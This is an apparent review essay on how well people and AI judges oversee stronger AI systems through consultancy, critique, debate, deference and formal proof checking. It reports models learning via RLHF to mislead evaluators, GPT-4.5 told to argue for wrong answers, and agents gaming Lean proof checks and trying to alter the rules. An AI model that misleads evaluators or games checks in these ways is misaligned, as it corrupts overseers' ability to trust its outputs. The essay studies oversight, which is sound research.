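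Confirmation bias could undermine otherwise sound oversight methods. Many experiments compare a method with ordinary consultancy, where the adviser argues for an assigned answer that is usually right half the time, so someone who always follows the adviser scores 50%. Recchia and colleagues used open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it would itself give, and always following it would score 75%. A method can therefore beat ordinary consultancy and still be worse than simply deferring to the model. Open consultancy is also closer to everyday use, because a user typically reviews a single model's answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out.

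Recchia and colleagues warn of "implicit consultancy", in which evaluators know or can guess the model's answer before they apply any oversight method. Suppose a developer asks staff to find out whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share human goals. The staff already know the claim, have seen the model be right about many other things, and work for an employer that would probably like the claim to be true. They may read whatever the oversight method turns up as confirmation.

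The experiments don't test this directly, because participants either read the model's answer or could ask for it, and never had to guess it. Recchia and colleagues suggest that researchers give judges a biased starting belief to see which methods still work.

### Tests with newer models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old. Stronger models make fewer mistakes but can also defend them better. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, described earlier, students discussed five science and reasoning questions with GPT-4.5. The researchers had told it to argue for assigned answers and allowed it to make things up. On the last question, it always disagreed with the student's first answer.

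When students got no feedback on their answers, the model persuaded 89% of them on the last question if it had been wrong in all four earlier conversations, and 90% if it had been right in all four. In the experiment with feedback, accuracy on the last question fell from 51% before the conversation to 47% after it, about what students would have scored by always switching to the model's answer. Conversations in that experiment averaged only 1.2 minutes, so few students can have questioned the model thoroughly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a similar result for a single adviser, with accuracy going from 51% to 49%, but judges who followed a debate improved.

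The model had more influence in a conversation than when it only stated an answer. In another of the experiments with GPT-4.5, the last question was one that the student had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. A message that only stated the wrong answer persuaded 17% of students to adopt it, while a conversation, in which students could question the model but also heard its arguments, persuaded 42%.

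Students resisted false arguments better on subjects where they were already confident. Their first conversation was always about a question on such a subject, and the model changed their answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. The last question in the first two experiments was one they were unsure about, and there the model was just as persuasive when wrong as when right. Like the strategy of answering what one knows, this resistance protects people least on the questions where they most need help.

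Experts can miss an AI system's errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the errors and with 10% of the correct assessments. Even when they recognised a problem, they often left their own ratings unchanged.

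## Do AI critiques and debates help non-experts judge a stronger AI system?

People who question an AI system or research its answers have to find its errors themselves, but a second AI system could do some of that work. In critique, a model lists possible flaws in an answer and a person decides which are real. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person picks one. Both methods rely on the idea that people can recognise an error more easily once someone has pointed it out.

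### Critique

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to criticise summaries of stories and articles. They asked people to list as many flaws in a summary as they could, either unaided or with up to eight of the model's critiques. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to spot. People found this flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them.

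People could adopt a critique with one click, and they edited only 15.3% of the ones they adopted. To check whether people were accepting bad critiques, the researchers asked the writers of the misleading summaries to judge the flaws people listed. The writers considered 71% of the flaws valid when people had AI help and 73% when they didn't, so people had not become much less selective. But people with AI help listed more flaws, so the number of valid flaws per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

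Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily make a person's verdict more accurate. Suppose 10 out of 100 computer programs contain a bug. A critic finds the bug in 8 of those 10 programs, but also invents bugs in 27 of the 90 good ones. A reviewer who believes every criticism will reject 8 faulty programs and 27 good ones, and so judge 71 of the 100 correctly, compared with 90 for a reviewer who approves every program unread. To benefit from the critic, people need to tell its real bugs from its invented ones.

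*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) found that an AI critic, CriticGPT, caught more bugs in AI-written code than paid human reviewers did, but also reported some bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers working with critics caught about as many bugs as the critics alone and reported fewer false ones, which is some evidence that people can filter out a critic's errors. These reviewers could read code, so the result may not apply to people who can't.

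A person can also reject a faulty answer for the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most oversight experiments measure whether judges reach the right verdict but seldom check whether they found the actual error. Someone who rejects a faulty proof because of a flaw that isn't there is scored as correct, but may well approve the next faulty proof. *FindTheFlaws* provides solutions in which experts have marked the errors, so researchers can test whether judges find them.

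Critics may also fail to mention flaws they can detect. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at recognising that a summary was flawed than at explaining what was wrong with it, and larger models did not clearly close the gap. A person who takes a short list of criticisms as a sign of quality would then miss the unmentioned flaws, which is an error of omission.

### How debate works

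Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train and supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. Most experiments follow roughly these steps:

1. Two debaters, often copies of the same model, receive a question and are each assigned a different answer.
2. Each writes an opening argument without seeing the other's.
3. In later rounds, each debater reads the earlier arguments, criticises the opponent's case and defends its own.
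4. The judge reads the exchange, sometimes asks questions, and picks an answer.

The case for debate is that lying may be harder than refuting a lie. A debater defending a false answer needs a story that fits every relevant fact, while the opponent only has to show the judge one fact that contradicts the story. The judge only has to understand why that fact matters, not find it. If developers reward models for winning, the models should learn to avoid claims that an equally capable opponent can refute.

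This advantage could disappear if the truth is hard to explain. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia et al.) gives the example of a model arguing about which word is most likely to come next in a document. The model may recognise the right word from patterns it can't explain, and find another word easier to defend. Training it to win debates could then teach it to choose the more defensible word. A dishonest debater might also make an argument so complicated that its opponent can't show the judge the flaw.

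### Debates about a hidden story

The first successful tests with human judges used questions about short science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, most of them student debaters, as both debaters and judges. Debaters could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine quotations. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI debaters with a similar quotation tool. Both studies compared debate with ordinary consultancy, where a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

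| Debaters and judges | Debate | Consultancy | Judge without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% | – |
| GPT-4 debaters, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo debaters, human judges (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo debaters, AI judges (Khan and colleagues) | 76% | 54% | 48% |

In the earlier study, debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 was the debater. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as human debaters did and often repeated itself. It was also bad at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 adviser argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. Khan and colleagues got better arguments from GPT-4 Turbo by generating 16 versions of each and having a model pick the most persuasive.

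AI judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when advisers were. A persuasive adviser can mislead a judge who hears nobody else. In a debate, more persuasive models were better at defending both the right and the wrong answer, but they improved more at defending the right one.

These results depended on the quotations. When Khan and colleagues removed them, AI judges became less accurate because debaters could make up a version of the story that suited their answer. AI judges did best when they saw quotations without any arguments. Similarly, in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, evidence helped people, but the AI's reasoning and verdicts could mislead them. Debate may therefore have worked largely because each debater had a reason to find the passages that its opponent would rather leave out. In consultancy, the judge had to get those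 passages from the adviser. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of judges' mistakes with human advisers, the judge had failed to get important evidence from an adviser arguing for the wrong answer.

### Comparing debate with a better adviser

Ordinary consultancy is easy to beat, since its adviser is right no more often than chance. Michael and colleagues chose it because it represents a worst case, in which training has taught a model to sound truthful whether or not it is, and because it gives the judge no reason to favour the adviser's answer in advance.

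In open consultancy, the result depends on how often the adviser's own answer is right. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 60% of the time when a human adviser argued for the wrong answer. The 74% average then implies that they were right about 88% of the time when the adviser argued for the right one. If judges respond in the same way to an adviser who is right with probability q, their accuracy is:

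0.88q + 0.60(1 − q)

Judges with an adviser would match debate's 84% accuracy if the adviser were right about 86% of the time. Michael and colleagues estimate that someone who has read the story can answer about 92.5% of the questions correctly. With an adviser that accurate, judges would score about 86%, slightly more than with debate, and a judge who always accepted the adviser's answer would score 92.5%. In this setting, debate is better only if the adviser is likely to be wrong or dishonest more than about one time in seven.

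### COVID-19 claims and prior beliefs

Judges had no prior opinions about the stories. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on COVID-19, a subject people did have opinions about. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether a factual claim was true, spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser, and then judged the claim again. The debaters and the adviser could cite reference sources.

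Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy, which used a single adviser, changed it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Final accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy by 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics. The paper cites these gaps to support its claim that debate helped people with mainstream views most, but debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The gaps differ because consultancy made people with mainstream views less accurate and sceptics more accurate. The paper also gives two p-values for the sceptics' gap, 0.2 in the text and less than 0.01 in a caption, so the gap is weak evidence that debate works better than consultancy for sceptics.

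The results for consultancy can be split by whether the adviser was right:

| Adviser's position | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 218 | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| Wrong | 230 | 60.9% | 37.4% |

The adviser raised accuracy by 22 points when it was right and lowered it by about 24 when it was wrong. People had some ability to tell right advice from wrong. Among those who initially disagreed with the adviser, 74.7% switched to its answer when it was right and 50.7% when it was wrong. But half of the people who started with the right answer gave it up after talking to a wrong adviser.

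By the same calculation, consultancy would match debate's 70.1% if the adviser were right about 70% of the time. Someone with a more accurate adviser might therefore do better with consultancy than with debate. The experiment also had no group that only read the reference sources, so it can't show whether judges did better with the arguments than they would have with the sources alone.

### Debates between newer models

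*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. In one debate, one copy argued that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, citing Concorde as proof that such flights existed. The other argued that there had been nothing to ban because nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner. Participants had agreed not to look anything up, and the debaters had no tool for showing them verified quotations.

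Each person chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a single adviser, and then chose again. The table gives numbers of people, calculated from the paper's percentages.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |

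Debate's main advantage was that it talked few people out of a right answer. Consultancy corrected a similar number of wrong answers, but 18 of 41 people switched from a right answer to a wrong one, compared with 4 of 38 for debate. Rahman and colleagues found a similar difference among people with mainstream views, who went from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debates. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73% without making them more accurate.

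The 16-point gain from debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but it is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing. Flipping a coin after the debate would have raised their accuracy by about nine points on average. People who were wrong switched answers more often than people who were right (35% versus 11%), so they weren't switching at random. But their final accuracy of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points, so they may have ended up no better than chance.

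The paper reports no direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges. A rough calculation suggests that the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.24). The difference in how much the groups improved is less likely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.03), but the debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. The results are encouraging for debate, but they don't establish that it beats even consultancy in which the adviser is wrong half the time.

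Another group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same general topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand. The result was not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests), so it provides little evidence for Carro and colleagues' suggestion that the benefit of debate carried over to related questions.

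### Panels of judges

Combining several people's verdicts gave the highest accuracy. Carro and colleagues took 216 people from three of their experiments and formed 72 groups of three, matching people who had read the same debate. The groups' majority votes were correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When confident people's votes counted for more, accuracy was 45.8% before and 65.3% after. The two methods differ by only two groups out of 72, so there is little evidence that the weighting helped.

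The groups never met, because the researchers formed them after collecting the data. Some of their improvement comes from the arithmetic of voting. If three people are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability:

p²(3 − 2p)

A majority vote is more accurate than the individual voters if their accuracy is above 50%, and less accurate if it is below. If individual accuracy rises from 41.3% to 57.6%, as in the debate experiment, the accuracy of a majority of three rises from about 37% to 61%. Voting increases the gain from 16 points to 24, although no individual judges the debate any better. In practice the gain is likely to be smaller, because people who read the same debate may fall for the same bad argument.

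Weighted voting also left groups below chance when most members started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had ever built a supersonic aircraft. These groups, which made up half of the total, improved from 19.4% to 44.4%.

In another experiment, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups. Discussion did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their confidence rose from 66% to 71%. Panels of AI judges had a similar problem. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. Judges in the minority were no more likely to keep a right answer than a wrong one. Discussion did help panels of seven that mixed different AI models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

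### Human and AI judges

Developers want to use AI judges because people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues found that debate often failed to help AI judges and sometimes made them much worse.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
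| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Among the AI judges, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. People improved more than any AI judge, but every AI judge was more accurate before the debate than people were after it. The models' training data probably included many of the answers, so debate gave them less new information and could still lead them to switch from right answers to wrong ones. On the hidden stories, whose answers neither people nor AI judges could have seen before, debate helped both, and people were more accurate than the AI judges.

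AI judges also respond to factors unrelated to the quality of an argument. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the right answer came first, and 42.4% when it came second. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges favoured longer arguments and sometimes believed unverified quotations despite instructions not to trust them. Averaging results over both argument orders and limiting the length of arguments reduce some of these biases, but they don't make a judge better at assessing what the debaters say.

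*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with open consultancy, using AI models as judges. In open consultancy, one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. In debate, a critic could also agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. Developers could use such verdicts as rewards in training, where approving a wrong solution would reinforce flawed reasoning.

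In the main tests, the critic raised judges' macro-F1 scores by 14 to 16 points in three of the five model pairings and hardly changed them in the other two. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In this setting, a single critique provided nearly all the benefit of a longer debate.

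Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks its objections instead of relying on the critic's word. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked the solution much less often once a critic had given its opinion, so AI judges can defer too. The study can't show how much each condition matters, because it had only five pairings and both conditions failed in the same two.

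### Does debate reduce deference?

Debate makes people less likely to adopt an adviser's wrong answer, but this doesn't show that they assess the arguments well. They may keep the answer they started with because the two sides are equally persuasive. Researchers can detect over-reliance on a single adviser by comparing cases where the adviser was right with cases where it was wrong. This comparison doesn't work for a debate, which presents both answers and recommends neither.

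Judges could also be trusting whichever debater argues better. Khan and colleagues tested this indirectly in a tournament between debaters of different skill, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, but the strongest predictor of a debater's overall persuasiveness was the model it used. So the judge responded to both truth and skill. The accuracy figures for debate come from matches between copies of the same model, so neither side had an advantage in skill. Human judges also depend on the debaters' skill. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of judges' mistakes in debates between people, the debater with the right answer had failed to use important evidence.

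Debate therefore reduces deference to a single adviser, but it can lead people to trust whichever debater argues better. That trust is least dangerous when the debaters are equally skilled and the judge can check what they say. Both conditions held in the hidden-story experiments, where people reached 78% to 88% accuracy. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, the debaters were equally skilled but people could not check their claims, and accuracy after debate was not clearly above chance. The experiments differ in too many other ways to conclude that verified evidence explains the gap.

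A more direct test would randomly assign the stronger of two debaters to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and compare people's accuracy in the two cases. When the stronger debater argues for the wrong answer, accuracy should fall only slightly if people judge the arguments well, but much more if they trust whoever argues better.

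## What is a human verdict worth when the human relies on the tool?

Someone who checks a claim for their own purposes mainly wants the right answer. If a tool is more accurate than they are and they can't tell when it errs, they will be right most often by always following it. Someone who oversees an AI system also needs to find out how much other people can trust it, which they can't learn by always following it.

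### The case for deference

Philosophers disagree about how far laypeople should defer to experts. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) surveys the debate and notes that people also treat instruments and other information systems as authorities, which means many of the arguments apply to AI tools.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends an especially strong form of deference, which Jäger calls preemptionism. On this view, an authority's belief in a claim p is a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". Suppose a patient has read two articles about a drug and then learns what a pharmacologist thinks of it. The patient should adopt the pharmacologist's opinion and stop basing the belief on the articles, but doesn't have to forget them.

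The main argument for it is about track records. Joseph Raz, whose work on political authority inspired Zagzebski, wrote that by endorsing an authority's judgment "my rate of mistakes declines and equals that of the authority". People who make exceptions will sometimes overrule the authority, and will usually be wrong when they do.

In the 100-claim example from the first section, the tool is right on 80 claims and the unaided person on 70. If each claim has only two possible verdicts, they disagree on 38 claims, and the tool is right on 24 of these, or 63%. So a person who disagrees with the tool should switch to its answer every time, unless they have some other sign that it has made a mistake. The person who weighs the tool's answers has such signs and gets 86 claims right. Raz compares following an authority with working alone, so his argument doesn't rule out that such a person can do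 better than the tool.

Preemptionism also has a drawback for people who can't spot the tool's mistakes. Someone who discards their own view should be 80% confident in every answer. Someone who keeps it as evidence should be about 90% confident when the tool agrees with them and 63% when it doesn't. Both give the same answers, but only the second person knows which ones most need another check. In an earlier article, *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger likewise finds preemptionism especially problematic when the person and the authority already agree.

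### Noticing that an authority has failed

Jennifer Lackey objects that preemptionism gives people no way to correct beliefs they learned from bad authorities. Someone who grows up among extremists may sincerely judge that the group's leaders are more likely than anyone else to be right. If the leaders' opinions then replace the person's own reasons, the person has no basis left for questioning them.

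Zagzebski (2017) holds in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* that the only test of a belief is whether it survives conscientious reflection on everything else in one's mind, now and in the future. This test is a weak safeguard in Lackey's example, because most of what the person would reflect on came from the same leaders.

Thomas Grundmann replies that laypeople can use checks that require no expertise. They can notice that an authority has made a logical mistake, that other authorities disagree with it, or that its claim implies something false in another field. For example, a patient can stop trusting a doctor who suddenly prescribes 4,000 pills a day. Jäger accepts that such checks sometimes work but points out that they won't always be available.

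They are also of limited use against AI errors. In the experiment where people questioned GPT-3.5, looking for contradictions exposed only about a fifth of the errors. Asking a second AI system may not help either, since teams using AI to answer questions were misled more often when two systems gave the same wrong answer.

Lackey concludes in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) that people should have no general policy of adding an authority's opinion to their own reasons or of replacing their reasons with it. Hexsel defends a narrower version of preemptionism against Lackey and argues that it doesn't leave people at the mercy of predatory authorities. Jäger takes a position between the extremes, holding that full deference may be right when a person knows nothing about the subject and knows that the authority is highly reliable.

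Most users of a verification tool can't establish its reliability themselves, but they could rely on people who have tested it, such as overseers. Recchia and colleagues call the resulting problem a "dependency trap". People most want AI help where human judgment is unreliable, but they need human judgment to be confident that the AI is reliable there.

### What agreement shows

Suppose a developer asks each of the three people in the 100-claim example to review the tool's verdicts and wants to know how much their approval is worth.

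| Reviewer | Verdicts approved | Approved verdicts that are right | Chance that an approved verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the tool | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Works unaided | 62 | 56 | 90% |
| Weighs the tool's answer | 78 | 72 | 92% |

The follower's approval gives the developer no new information, because the developer would have been 80% confident in each verdict without it. The unaided person's approval is much more informative, but the follower is right more often, so a developer who chose reviewers by accuracy alone would prefer the follower.

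With two possible verdicts per claim, the chance that the tool is right when the person agrees with it is:

q·a_R / (q·a_R + (1−q)(1−a_W))

As before, q is the tool's accuracy, a_R is the person's accuracy on claims the tool gets right, and a_W is the person's accuracy on claims it gets wrong. Agreement is evidence for the tool only if the person is more likely to agree when it is right than when it is wrong.

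The developer can also use disagreement to detect that the tool has got worse. If the tool's accuracy fell from 80% to 50% and the reviewers responded as before, the unaided person would reject 50 of 100 verdicts instead of 38, the weigher would reject 40 instead of 22, and the follower would still approve all 100.

An independent reviewer can also be useless if they make the same mistakes as the tool. For example, someone working alone might be right on 83% of the claims the tool gets right, but only 17% of those it gets wrong. They would be 70% accurate overall, but they would agree with the tool 83% of the time whether it is right or wrong, so their approval would leave the chance that the tool is right at 80%. The person and the tool could share errors because they learned from the same misleading web pages, or because a claim has a seemingly obvious answer that is false.

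For the same reason, more reviewers help only if their errors differ. If three unaided people all approve a verdict, and their errors are independent of one another's and of the tool's, the chance that it is right rises to 98%, but with three followers it stays at 80%. Routing by confidence worked for Jain and colleagues partly because people and the AI tended to make different mistakes.

We can apply the formula to two of the fact-checking experiments described earlier. Jain and colleagues' tool was right on 60.5% of the sentences in their main comparison, and the ChatGPT explanations that Si and colleagues tested were right on 78% of claims.

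| Experiment | What people saw | People's accuracy | Chance that the tool is right when a person agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | No AI help | 67% | 74% |
| Jain and colleagues | Search results and evidence | 73% | 77% |
| Jain and colleagues | Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 70% | 71% |
| Si and colleagues | Claim only | 59% | 81% |
| Si and colleagues | Wikipedia passages | 73% | 86% |
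| Si and colleagues | ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 83% |

In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, people who saw the tool's reasoning and verdicts were slightly more accurate than people without AI help, but their agreement was slightly less informative. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who saw explanations and people who read passages were about equally accurate, but agreement was more informative from those who read passages. The differences are only a few percentage points, and the figures are rough because they treat every answer as one of two verdicts and one figure relies on an estimated score. But in both experiments, agreement was most informative from people who saw evidence without the tool's conclusion.

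### Training on approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones they rated highly. If the raters approve everything, the model can't learn from their ratings to give right answers rather than wrong ones. If they copy the verdicts of a verification tool, the model learns to give answers the tool approves, even where the tool is wrong.

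Suppose the 100 verdicts in the example are answers from a model in training, and the developer trains it further on the 78 that the weigher approves. Of these, 72 are right and six are wrong. The weigher missed these six errors, so training reinforces the kind of mistake that the weigher is worst at catching.

Now suppose the model learns to make its mistakes more convincing. It still gets 80 answers right, but the weigher now approves 12 of the 20 wrong ones. The approval rate rises from 78% to 84%, while the chance that an approved answer is right falls from 92% to 86%. A developer who sees only the ratings would think the model had improved.

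In an early example of this pattern, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), researchers trained models with a standard form of RLHF, without telling them to mislead anyone. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether the models' computer programs and answers to questions about long stories were correct. Training made the models better at convincing people that they were right, but no better at the tasks. People approved incorrect answers more often, by 24.1% for the stories and 18.3% for the programs.

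The models are now old, and people with more time might have caught more of the errors. The experiment also tested whether people could resist wrong answers, not how they used a separate verification tool. A good tool could have helped them, unless it marked the same wrong answers as correct, which might well happen if it were built from the same model or trained on the same ratings.

More recent evidence on persuasion is consistent with this, at least for subjects that people know little about. When students were unsure about a question, discussed it with GPT-4.5 and got no feedback, the model persuaded about nine in ten of them, regardless of whether its earlier advice had been right. AI judges in the hidden-story experiments also became less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive.

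But persuasiveness alone doesn't show that people judge badly. Someone who gives up a false belief after seeing good evidence has been persuaded and has judged well. An experiment that measures only how many people change their minds, or how far, can't distinguish this person from someone who accepts a fluent falsehood, so studies of persuasion also need to separate cases where the system is right from cases where it is wrong. A system that persuades people equally often in both cases will still make them more accurate if it is usually right, but an overseer can't learn from their approval whether a particular answer is correct.

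### Proof checkers

Deferring to a tool is much safer when people can establish its reliability without relying on the AI system they are checking. Proof checkers are the clearest example. In a language such as Lean or Rocq, every step of a mathematical proof must follow explicit rules, and a program called a kernel checks each step. A language model may write the proof, but its fluency has no effect on the kernel. If the kernel is sound, any proof it accepts is valid, however unreliable the model is.

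Proof checkers let people rely on proofs they could never read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof for which its model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean. The theorem itself fits in one sentence: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A mathematician can defer to Lean's proof-checking kernel on the 13 million lines and concentrate on whether the formal statement and its definitions match that sentence.

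With software, deciding what to prove is harder. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), written with the company Theorem, reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these tests and show that, for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

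Rocq's kernel checked the proofs, so users don't have to take Claude's word for them. But the guarantee applies to a mathematical model of a single-threaded program running on one type of processor with a fixed amount of memory. It doesn't rule out other bugs, so a library that returned the wrong answer without crashing could still pass. Users have to judge whether the proved property is the one they need and whether the model matches their computer. Anthropic is publishing the parts that people have to trust and has invited outsiders to check them.

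These parts can be much smaller than the proofs. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted material. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) lists what people still need to review in a similar project: whether the specification is right, whether the team proved the right properties, and what the proofs assume.

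A program can have mistakes that even a perfect proof doesn't cover. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a test of a program verified in Lean. The test found no memory errors in the application code in 105 million runs, but it did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered.

### Proving the wrong statement

A proof can also be valid but prove something other than what people intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that, roughly, an unbroken curve over a closed stretch of the number line has a highest point. One plausible formal version is false because it doesn't require the stretch to contain any points. Another is true but trivial because comparing each point with itself satisfies it. Systems that translate mathematics into Lean currently accept both, along with the correct version. The kernel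 would reject any proof of the false version but accept a proof of the trivial one.

An AI translator can turn a mistake into a valid theorem. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which a translator received the deliberately false step that if 3^x is 5, then 3^(x+2) is 51. The correct value is 45. The translator treated x as a natural number, but 3^x is not 5 for any natural number. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, also cite an AI agent that got 89.5% of graduate-level statements to compile in Lean, although only 60.5% were faithful to the original. About a third of the statements that compiled therefore had the wrong meaning.

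AI agents can exploit this gap when their task is to get a proof accepted. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project to translate a long research proof into Lean, in which agents repeatedly found ways to pass the automated checks without completing the intended mathematics. The researchers had to keep updating the checks and prevent the agents from changing the rules. They expect that keeping the formal version true to the original will become the main job of human experts.

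Non-experts may find this job very difficult. *STL* (2023) tested whether people could use formal specifications to judge how a system would behave, and concluded that the specifications are not inherently understandable to humans. Experts in formal methods overestimated how understandable the specifications are. Many everyday claims also have no agreed formal version. A kernel can't check whether people with pancreatic cancer should avoid high-fat foods, because the answer depends on medical evidence.

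One remedy is to translate the formal version back into ordinary language. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for students who know no Lean. It translates each step of a student's proof into Lean, checks it, and explains in plain language how it interpreted the step. The student can then judge whether the system checked the right thing.

A translator could still correct a flawed step without telling the student, so that the system checks something the student didn't write. Guo and colleagues designed the system to avoid this, because students couldn't then tell whether the system had understood and checked their own reasoning. To notice such a correction, students have to compare the system's version with what they meant, when they may not know exactly what they should have meant.
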